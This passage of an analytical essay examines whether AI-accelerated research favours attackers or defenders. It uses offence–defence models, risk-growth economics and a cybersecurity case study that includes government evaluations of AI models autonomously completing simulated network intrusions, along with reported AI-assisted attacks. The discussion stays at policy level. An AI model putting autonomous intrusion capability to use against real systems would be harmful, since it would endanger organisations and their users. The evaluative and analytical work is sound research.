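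Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios, such as easy nukes, can support stronger government, while others, such as a permanent world tyranny, count against it, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. This is a good objection to basing drastic policies on a thought experiment, but it does not make the dangerous technology any less likely to exist.

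### Choosing what to invent

The urn metaphor is also misleading because it suggests that people draw inventions blindly and will eventually draw them all. Nielsen argues that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology advances. Which ones people find therefore depends on what they look for and on the institutions that guide their search.

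Bostrom anticipates part of this objection and amends the metaphor. The balls could have textures that hint at their colour, so that people can avoid some of the worst. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not be worth making bombs easier to build. Some balls could also be tied together with string, so that drawing one pulls out others. A harmless discovery might then lead to a dangerous one, which makes the dangerous ones harder to avoid.

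Researchers could reduce the risk considerably even if they avoided only some dangerous technologies. If they recognised and avoided half of them, the chance that 50 independent lines of research would yield at least one would fall from 64% to about 39%. If they avoided nine out of ten, it would fall to about 10%.

But in Bostrom's last amendment to the urn metaphor, many people reach into the urn at once. A decision to leave a technology alone works only if everyone able to develop it makes the same decision. If 20 laboratories could develop it, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back would be only 36%. If AI let small teams do work that now requires a large laboratory, many more groups would have to hold back.

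## Whether faster progress helps attackers more than defenders

A dangerous technology does much less harm if a defence against it is ready in time. Premise 3 of the argument from acceleration is that the defence will come too late. The obvious objection is that AI will help defenders as well as attackers, and if both sides do everything ten times faster, the side that would have finished first still will.

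This is correct if AI speeds up everything equally. But research is only part of what defenders have to do, and the rest may be much harder to speed up.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between when an attack becomes feasible and when an adequate defence is in place. Suppose attackers and defenders start on the same day. The attack takes 30 months of research. The defence takes 24 months of research and then 12 months of deployment, such as making and distributing a vaccine or updating millions of machines. The defence is therefore ready after 36 months, which leaves an exposure window of 6 months.

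Now suppose AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't affect deployment. The attack takes 3 months and the defence takes 2.4 + 12 = 14.4 months. The window grows to 11.4 months, even though research has sped up equally for both sides. If AI sped up deployment tenfold as well, the defence would take 3.6 months and the window would shrink to 0.6 months.

The window grows in the first case because the defenders' research was 6 months shorter than the attackers', which made up for half of the time they needed for deployment. Faster research cuts that lead to 0.6 months. If research goes *s* times faster, the window in months is

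12 − 6/*s*

so it gets closer and closer to the full 12 months of deployment.

Faster research lengthens the window only if defenders would have finished their research first. If the defence needed 36 months of research, the window would be 18 months, and tenfold faster research would shorten it to 12.6. If nobody foresees the attack and defenders start work only when it becomes feasible, faster research shortens the window from 36 months to 14.4.

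### How often new threats arrive

Faster research also produces new threats more often. If a new threat appears every 60 months and each opens a 6-month window of exposure, the world is exposed 10% of the time. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a new threat appears every 6 months and each window lasts 11.4 months. Each window then opens before the previous one closes, so the world is always exposed, usually to two threats at once.

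| What becomes ten times faster | Exposure window | Time between threats | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 60 months | 10% |
| Research only | 11.4 months | 6 months | 100% |
| Research and deployment | 0.6 months | 6 months | 10% |

The regular schedule exaggerates this a little. If threats arrived at random, there would be some gaps, and the world would be exposed about 85% of the time.

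More frequent threats can increase total exposure even when each window is shorter. In the case where the window shrinks from 18 months to 12.6, the share of time exposed rises from 30% to 100%. To keep exposure at 10% in the original example, defenders would have to cut deployment time from 12 months to 1.2.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers don't face this constraint, because a failed attack usually does them little harm.

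### When attackers have to wait too

Attackers may also have slow physical work to do, such as growing an organism or building a missile. Suppose the attack's 30 months consist of 18 months of research and 12 months of building. With tenfold faster research, the attack takes 13.8 months and the defence still takes 14.4, so the window is only 0.6 months. If the attack instead needed 15 months of research and 15 months of building, it would take 16.5 months, and the defence would be ready first.

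As research becomes very fast, the window approaches the defenders' deployment time minus the attackers' building time. Faster research is therefore most dangerous when the attack is nearly all research and the defence is nearly all deployment. This is close to true of an attack on the software of a water plant that cannot stop for updates, but much less true of an arms race between two states that both have to build hardware.

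Two recent mathematical models of computer security reach similar conclusions. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats a system's open flaws as a queue, which grows as flaws arrive and shrinks as defenders deal with them. If AI makes both sides four times faster, the queue's typical length does not change, but if AI speeds up only attackers, the queue and the rate of successful exploits both grow significantly. Even when both sides speed up equally, the number of exploits rises, because if every process runs four times as fast, one year contains as many exploits as four years did before.

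The second model, in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), also lets the number of active attackers grow. Defenders have to discover flaws as well as patch them, and the slower step limits them, so fast patching is not enough if discovery is slow. In one numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unlimited.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe on scale

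Faster research can help attackers even if deployment takes no time. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the offence–defence balance changes when both sides invest more. They count better tools as extra investment, so their model also covers AI that makes each side more productive.

They use a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for each combination of investments:

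expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Doubling both the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D*, can change the outcome even though their ratio stays the same. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past, so doubling the defender's spending much more than doubles its protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have helped the French.

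Their model of a ground invasion makes the effect precise. Attackers need more troops than defenders at a given point to break through, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fit there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. For example, a front might have ten points, each with room for at most one unit of force, and the attacker might need a 2:1 advantage to break through.

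- With 1 unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through.
- With 3 units on each side, the attacker fills three points, loses 0.6 at each and gets 1.2 through in total.
- With 5 units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

When attackers and defenders both invest more, the investment first helps attackers exploit gaps in defences and later helps defenders close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

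### A program with 100 flaws

The same pattern appears in their model of software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *q*. Defenders fix every flaw they find. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has a probability of *q*(1 − *q*). On average, the attacker alone therefore holds

100*q*(1 − *q*)

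flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker holds, on average | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | About 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If AI raised both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 10% to 50%, the attacker's stock of usable flaws would nearly triple. A further rise to 99% would almost eliminate it. But an attacker who needs only one flaw would keep a good chance of having one until both sides found nearly all of them. To bring that chance down to 1%, both sides would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws.

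The two sides need not be equally good at finding flaws. If attackers find 30% of the flaws and defenders find 60%, then on average 12 in every 100 flaws are known only to attackers. Raising both shares by half, to 45% and 90%, cuts this to 4.5. For any fixed ratio between the two shares, the number known only to attackers peaks when defenders find half of the flaws, or when attackers find them all if that happens first. Once defenders find more than half, a proportional improvement on both sides helps defenders.

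Nobody knows how many flaws most programs contain, so it is hard to tell which half of the curve a program is on. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the computer scientist Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found. His claim suggests that both sides were finding only a small share of the flaws. A later RAND Corporation study supported him but did not settle the question. Automated discovery has improved since then. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that seven teams in a 2025 competition found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.

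### Assumptions that could fail

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If they use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case where both find exactly the same flaws, the attacker knows of none that the defender has missed.

It also assumes that developers add no new flaws in the meantime. In practice they keep writing code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Even old code may contain so many flaws that better tools keep finding more. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between tools that only find flaws faster and more creative ones that keep finding new ones. The first kind helps defenders find most of the flaws early, perhaps before release. With the second kind, faster testing may just leave more flaws for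 attackers to use and defenders to repair.

A third assumption is that discoveries increase in proportion to effort until none are left. The last flaws are probably harder to find than the first, which would delay the benefit to defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes to their assumptions, including diminishing returns and correlated discoveries, and found that the basic pattern held.

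The model's treatment of time is a more serious limitation. All investment happens in a single round, and a flaw is harmless once defenders find it. The model therefore leaves out the deployment delay that caused the trouble in the exposure-window example. If a repair takes months to reach most users, attackers can exploit flaws that defenders have already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

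Finding flaws may not be what limits attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit.

### Where the defensive phase never comes

Offensive-then-defensive scaling does not always occur, but Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are together enough to produce it. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there, and enough investment must give the defender full coverage of every point. Lower investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

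Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 2 get through on average. If both sides fire a hundred times as many, 200 get through. A solid wall of interceptors would stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might do better. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

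Their model also describes only doing more of the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 article for general readers, contrasts Britain and Germany building more dreadnoughts with the invention of the dreadnought. The effects of a new kind of weapon are much harder to forecast, because attackers and defenders have to work out new tactics by trial and error. The argument from acceleration is largely about new kinds of weapon, so the model covers only part of it.

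### Risk per discovery and risk per year

If technology advanced more slowly, the world would face fewer new threats each year but would take longer to get through them all. We need to know what the risk depends on to tell whether faster progress changes the total risk or only makes it arrive sooner.

Some risks accumulate for as long as the world stays in a dangerous state. *State vs. step risk* calls these state risks, using a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For example, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to 63% over a century, but to only about 10% if faster progress makes the world safe after ten years.

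Other risks come from each new discovery, however long it takes to make. Suppose humanity will make ten dangerous discoveries and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18% whether the discoveries take a century or a decade, though faster progress would bring any catastrophe sooner.

The exposure-window example combines the two, because each discovery opens a window and the risk grows the longer it stays open. Suppose there will be ten threats in all, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it is feasible and undefended.

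| What becomes ten times faster | Total exposure to ten threats | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 months | 6% |
| Research only | 114 months | 11% |
| Research and deployment | 6 months | 0.6% |

Speeding up everything in the table makes the world much safer, because attackers have less time to act before each defence arrives. But if attackers also acted ten times faster, the monthly risk would rise to 1% and the total would return to about 6%, so in that case the original objection is exactly right.

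### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The best-known economic argument that faster progress reduces total risk began with an early draft by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in which he suggested that risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They consider existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is far worse than Bostrom's threshold of 15% dead.

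In their first model, the risk at any moment depends only on the level of technology. Let δ(*A*) be the yearly risk at technology level *A*. The cumulative risk *X* is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The probability of surviving is e^(−*X*). The rate of progress, d*A*/d*t*, is in the denominator, so faster progress means less time at each level and a smaller total *X*.

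If the yearly risk falls towards zero fast enough, *X* is finite and acceleration improves the chance of survival. If it does not, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration cannot change that, but a permanent one sometimes can, because moving faster through every later level may make *X* finite. A permanent halt makes catastrophe certain in both cases, because the world stays exposed forever to whatever risk it has when progress stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would not help, since people would largely have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

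This model gives no reason to expect that the risk will ever fall. The second model supplies one, which is that richer societies will pay more for safety. The yearly risk becomes

δ = *k* · *A*ᵅ · *x*ᵝ

where *k* is a constant and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society keeps rather than giving up for safety. Technology makes the world more dangerous, but a society that spends more on safety lowers *x* and so reduces the risk. At first people are poor and spend nothing on safety, so the risk rises with technology. Later they give up more and more consumption, and the risk falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

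Two conditions matter most. First, β has to be greater than α, meaning that a society could reduce the risk by holding its consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Second, extra consumption has to lose its value quickly as people get richer, at a rate measured by the parameter γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare has a ceiling. A very rich society then loses little by paying for safety and still has its whole future to protect. In the model, the chance of long-term survival is above zero only if γ is greater than 1.

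Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, which they consider a central estimate, and a current risk of 0.1% a year. In this example, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### When acceleration raises the total

The first model assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves, in which safety measures improve at the same pace however fast technology advances. The risk from technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, while safety measures divide it by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. The exposure-window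 example has the same problem, because research speeds up but deployment does not.

They also consider risk that comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. Doubling the pace of discovery halves the time it takes to reach any given level, so the effect on total risk depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total stays the same. If it rises by only 40%, the total falls by 30%. If it quadruples, the total doubles. The yearly risk could rise this steeply if many dangerous discoveries came at once and overwhelmed the people who had to deal with them.

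Good policy makes acceleration safer in this version too, especially if one safety measure covers many discoveries. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the saving from measures like wastewater testing, and that the effect of speed on this type of risk remains ambiguous.

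In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, according to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases the risk from new discoveries if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. There can then be a safest speed, beyond which acceleration increases total risk.

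2PM reads the paper as a case against any slowdown and argues that pausing only increases exposure. But catastrophe is certain only if the halt is permanent. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause adds about 0.1 percentage points to the cumulative risk, which could be worth accepting if people used the year well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this trade-off for AI, and whether a pause lowers the total risk depends on how productive safety research is during the pause.

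*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much depends on whether spending can reduce existential risk. In one of its scenarios, advanced AI runs the world without doing anything to reduce that risk, and faster growth increases the danger. When γ is well above 1, a planner would essentially never choose to have such AI, because no spending can make it safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where spending can reduce the risk, the same attitude to wealth leads society to spend heavily on safety.

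The date of a catastrophe also matters to people alive now, even if the total risk is the same. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the danger as extra mortality in each year of a "time of perils". If faster science brought the start of that period forward but not its end, more people alive today would die during it.

Good policy may be the hardest condition to satisfy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their main results that society balances consumption against safety optimally at every moment, but they cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. If research speeds up tenfold, a government that takes five years to pass a safety law has to regulate fifty years' worth of new technology at once. Unless lawmaking speeds up too, the model's reassuring result may not hold.

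## Cyberattack and cyberdefence as a test case

Computer security is where AI has advanced furthest, and its effects on attackers and defenders are already visible. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an August 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, gives two reasons for the early progress. AI companies invest heavily in coding ability because customers pay for it, and the same ability helps to find and exploit flaws. Attackers also need only a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory.

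### From a flaw to an installed repair

A flaw in a program does no harm until someone finds it and works out how to exploit it. It stops being dangerous once the program's maker has written a repair, known as a patch, and users have installed it. Different people do these jobs, and AI does not speed them all up equally.

| Step | Who does it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Attackers and defenders | Makes it much faster |
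| Exploiting it | Attackers | Makes it much faster |
| Writing the patch | The program's maker | Makes it faster, though flaws in hardware may have no easy patch |
| Installing the patch | Everyone who uses the program | Changes little unless AI also speeds up testing and approval |

The weak point in cyberdefence in 2017 was the installation of patches. Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows in March. Two months later the WannaCry worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Most of the victims could have installed the patch but had not.

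Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains why operators are slow to install patches. They may have to restart machines that people are using, and they need to know that a patch won't break anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in many industries and grounded airlines. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders more by speeding up patch testing than by writing patches faster.

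AI could make delays in installing security patches more dangerous. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study which found that turning a known flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. If attackers started work when a patch came out, an organisation that took two weeks to install it would have been protected a week before the average exploit was ready. If AI cut the three weeks to one day, the same two-week delay would leave the organisation exposed for 13 days. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone also cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

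### Lohn's arguments for each side

Lohn, a researcher at CSET, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He considered how AI, from today's systems to superhuman ones, might change each argument. The table gives four of the main arguments for each side.

| Argument | Whom it favours | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the network | Defenders | Small organisations could protect themselves as well as large ones do, but there may be more code to protect |
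| Defenders can limit the damage in advance, for example with backups and manual controls | Defenders | AI could identify risks that people overlook, but automation may remove the manual controls |
| An attack has to get past several layers of defence | Defenders | Defenders could run more layers, but attackers could get through them before anyone reacts |
| Defenders share what they learn | Defenders | A discovery by one AI defender could quickly protect the others |
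| One successful attack is often enough | Attackers | Attackers could make more attempts, so defenders would have to stop a larger share |
| Attackers choose the target and the time | Attackers | Attackers could seize opportunities faster, but there may be fewer easy targets |
| Defenders have to keep their systems running | Attackers | Testing could become faster, but users would still object to frequent restarts |
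| Many systems share the same components | Attackers | AI could find shared weaknesses, or copy the same mistake into more programs |

Some advantages depend on where the contest takes place. A company can run a large AI model inside its own network to scan all its software. An intruder who ran one there would risk detection, and so may have to use a smaller model. But this advantage doesn't help protect open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers for as long as they like.

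A weaker AI system can also beat a stronger one. Lohn imagines a defender whose system finds and blocks a million methods of attack, while the attacker's system finds only a thousand. If one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker can get in. If the defender had blocked 99.9% of the methods that the attacker's system might find, about one of the thousand would still work. But the attacker would have no working method if the stronger system found everything that the weaker one did. Many attacks also need several methods to work in succession, and each failure may reveal the attacker's techniques.

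Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in computer security, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and ways of achieving them. This fits the earlier point that the balance between attack and defence is specific to a particular pair of opponents. He calls his assessments preliminary, and they are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The arguments on each side are equal in number but may differ in strength.

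His summary for CSET does give conditions under which defenders would gain more than attackers. AI would have to reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders, and they would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. They could then take advantage of their ability to slow attackers down. For example, a network can require a person's approval before anyone deletes a large number of files, and an attacker whose software is ten times faster still has to wait for that person. The summary calls this defensive advantage "far from guaranteed".

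### Organisations that are slow to adopt defences

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual discussion of AI and security describes only the best defenders. Companies such as Google, which they call "leading-edge organizations", have large security teams and can adopt new methods quickly. Google has already used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw was fixed before release. "Trailing-edge organizations" rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

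Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and concentrate on more profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm requires $20,000 of skilled labour and has a 10% chance of earning $100,000. The expected return is only $10,000, so a criminal who wants money will leave the firm alone. If AI cut the cost to $1,000, the attack would be worth making even if better defences halved its chance of success.

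The average organisation can therefore become safer while the weakest become much less safe. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, for an expected total of 10. Then 80 of them adopt AI defences and their chance falls to 5%, while the other 20 do nothing and theirs rises to 25%. The expected total falls to 9, but the expected number among the 20 that did nothing rises from 2 to 5.

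Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. He thinks they have the most to gain from AI, because it could supply expertise they can't afford, and they have less to protect. Some might even become harder targets than large companies. Murphy and Stone doubt that they will make the effort in time, since companies tend to increase their security spending only after an attack. Companies also have an incentive to spend less than would be best for society, because customers bear part of the cost of a breach. Both views could be right, since Lohn describes what AI would make possible, while Murphy and Stone describe what managers are likely to do.

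The difference matters for the argument from acceleration because many operators of critical infrastructure are small and short of money. Even if the average number of breaches fell, serious risks would remain if the organisations left behind ran water systems and hospitals.

### What AI models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the most detailed series of results on AI cyberattack. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with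 16 for the next best model.

A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

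AISI also estimates how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and counts the task as within a model's ability if the model would succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

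These estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those. AISI also limits how much computing each model can use, so the estimates understate what the models can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus required only a 50% success rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but both show rapid growth.

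The tests leave out much of what protects real networks. The Last Ones has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real network, detection could stop many attacks. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, compared with 72% if the chance were 1%.

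In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated network called Zero Energy with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The network took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

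According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article also lists the test's limitations. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' security features. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

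The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. For organisations with nobody watching their networks at night, the test's lack of defenders is fairly realistic.

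The companies that make the most capable models can restrict who uses them for attacks. This protection lasts only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI did not know whether they would match the large jumps of that spring as quickly. By December it thought open-weight models might reach the level of the two Astra models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

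### Repairs and losses outside the tests

AI is helping defenders find flaws too. In July 2026 AISI described using several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and every model found something worth fixing. This is encouraging for organisations without the best model, but AISI has skilled engineers who could act on the findings. A company with no security staff might be unable to work through a long list of problems.

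AISI's estimates of growth cover only the attackers' side. They would be the same whether organisations were repairing flaws faster than ever or not at all, so they can't show how the balance between attack and defence is changing. Showing that requires evidence of how quickly defenders install repairs and how much damage attackers do.

Defenders plan to repair flaws much more slowly than they need to. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. In the British survey from 2025, most businesses had no policy of repairing them even within two weeks. Some may have improved since, but most would have had to cut their response time to hours in little more than a year.

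The attacks that governments disclosed in late 2026 caused disruption but no known disaster. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November. On 25 November, Canada discovered a breach of its online export permit system, which it restored three days later. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack that took some welfare and pensions services offline. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports all three cases and quotes the Canadian government's explanation that many of the methods were well known, but that AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster. That explanation is close to what Murphy and Stone predicted.

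In the European case, the attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a freely available AI security-testing program that carries out attacks largely on its own. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea using it. Italy and Switzerland have also warned of autonomous AI attacks on organisations in critical infrastructure.

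These cases show that attackers use AI against important targets, but they are weak evidence about how much AI has changed the balance between attack and defence. Governments were under frequent attack before attackers used AI, and nobody can tell how many of these breaches would have happened without it. Canada did not say whether the attackers had taken any information, so the losses may go beyond the days of lost service. But the public hears about breaches much more often than about attacks that AI helped to stop.

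### Whether a cyberattack could cause a catastrophe

The NotPetya worm of June 2017, which exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. That was roughly one eight-thousandth of world GDP that year. Bostrom's economic threshold, the loss of half of world GDP for ten years, would be about $400 trillion at the 2017 level, or 40,000 times the damage from NotPetya.

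Sustaining the damage for ten years is the harder part for an attacker. People can reinstall software and restore data from backups, and the knowledge of how to run an economy doesn't disappear with the computers. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million machines at nearly the same time, and most were working again within days. Unlike CrowdStrike, a determined attacker would interfere with the repairs, but it would have to keep doing so for years while the whole world tried to stop it.

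The other way to reach the threshold is to kill 15% of the world's people, which is more people than live in Europe and the United States combined. The most plausible route is probably a very long power failure that also cuts off water, food and medicine. An attack that physically damaged large transformers could have lasting effects, because replacements can take a year or more to arrive. But to kill that many people, it would have to damage different kinds of equipment in many countries at once and prevent operators from restoring even a basic supply by hand.

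Lohn also thinks cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than nuclear war or engineered pathogens. One reason is that defenders can limit in advance how much damage an attack could do. For example, governments do not connect nuclear arsenals to the open internet, however convenient that might be. This protection works even against an attack that nobody has foreseen. It weakens if organisations use AI to replace manual controls and the people who know how to use them. Lohn's example is a self-driving car with no steering wheel, which nobody could drive after an attack.

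So a cyberattack alone probably could not cause a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense as long as essential services can still run without their usual computers. It could contribute to one, because other dangerous technologies depend on computers. An attacker might steal the design of a weapon or disable the systems that warn of a missile attack. The catastrophe would then also depend on the weapon and on the people who used it or responded to the loss of warning.

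This limits what computer security can show about the argument from acceleration. Premise 1 is true here, since AI speeds up research in this field unusually strongly. Premise 3, that defences come too late, is often true for organisations that are slow to install patches. Premise 4 is also true, since criminals and states attack computers every day. But the damage is limited, so premise 2 probably fails. AI can therefore make attacks more frequent and expose the weakest defenders for longer without bringing civilisation near collapse. This does not show that the same acceleration would be harmless in a field where one attack could kill millions.

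The record is also less reassuring than the number of past attacks suggests. Lohn thinks cyberattacks may have had little strategic effect mainly because the major powers wanted to avoid escalation. If so, the most capable attackers have never tried to do as much harm as they could. Terrorists have carried out few cyberattacks, and he suggests they may have lacked the expertise. AI could give that expertise to groups with much less reason to hold back.

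## Engineered pathogens as a test case

Cyberattacks fall short of Bostrom's threshold mainly because people can repair most of the damage. Deaths from a disease are permanent, and a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker. Specialists therefore call engineered pathogens offence-dominant more often than any other technology.

### Why disease may favour the attacker

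A pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, whereas scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them to people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that a pathogen would do much of its damage before defenders could organise all this. Biology worries him far more than any other field, and he expects little from defence unless new technology shifts the balance.

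Suppose 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every week. After 10 weeks there would be about 100,000 infections, and after 20 weeks about 100 million. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 47 weeks after the virus's genome was published. Even if developers cut that time to 100 days, as several governments hope, about 2 million people would be infected before the first dose.

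The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that offence may currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It bases this on one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published in 2025. The study identifies five differences between attackers and defenders, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

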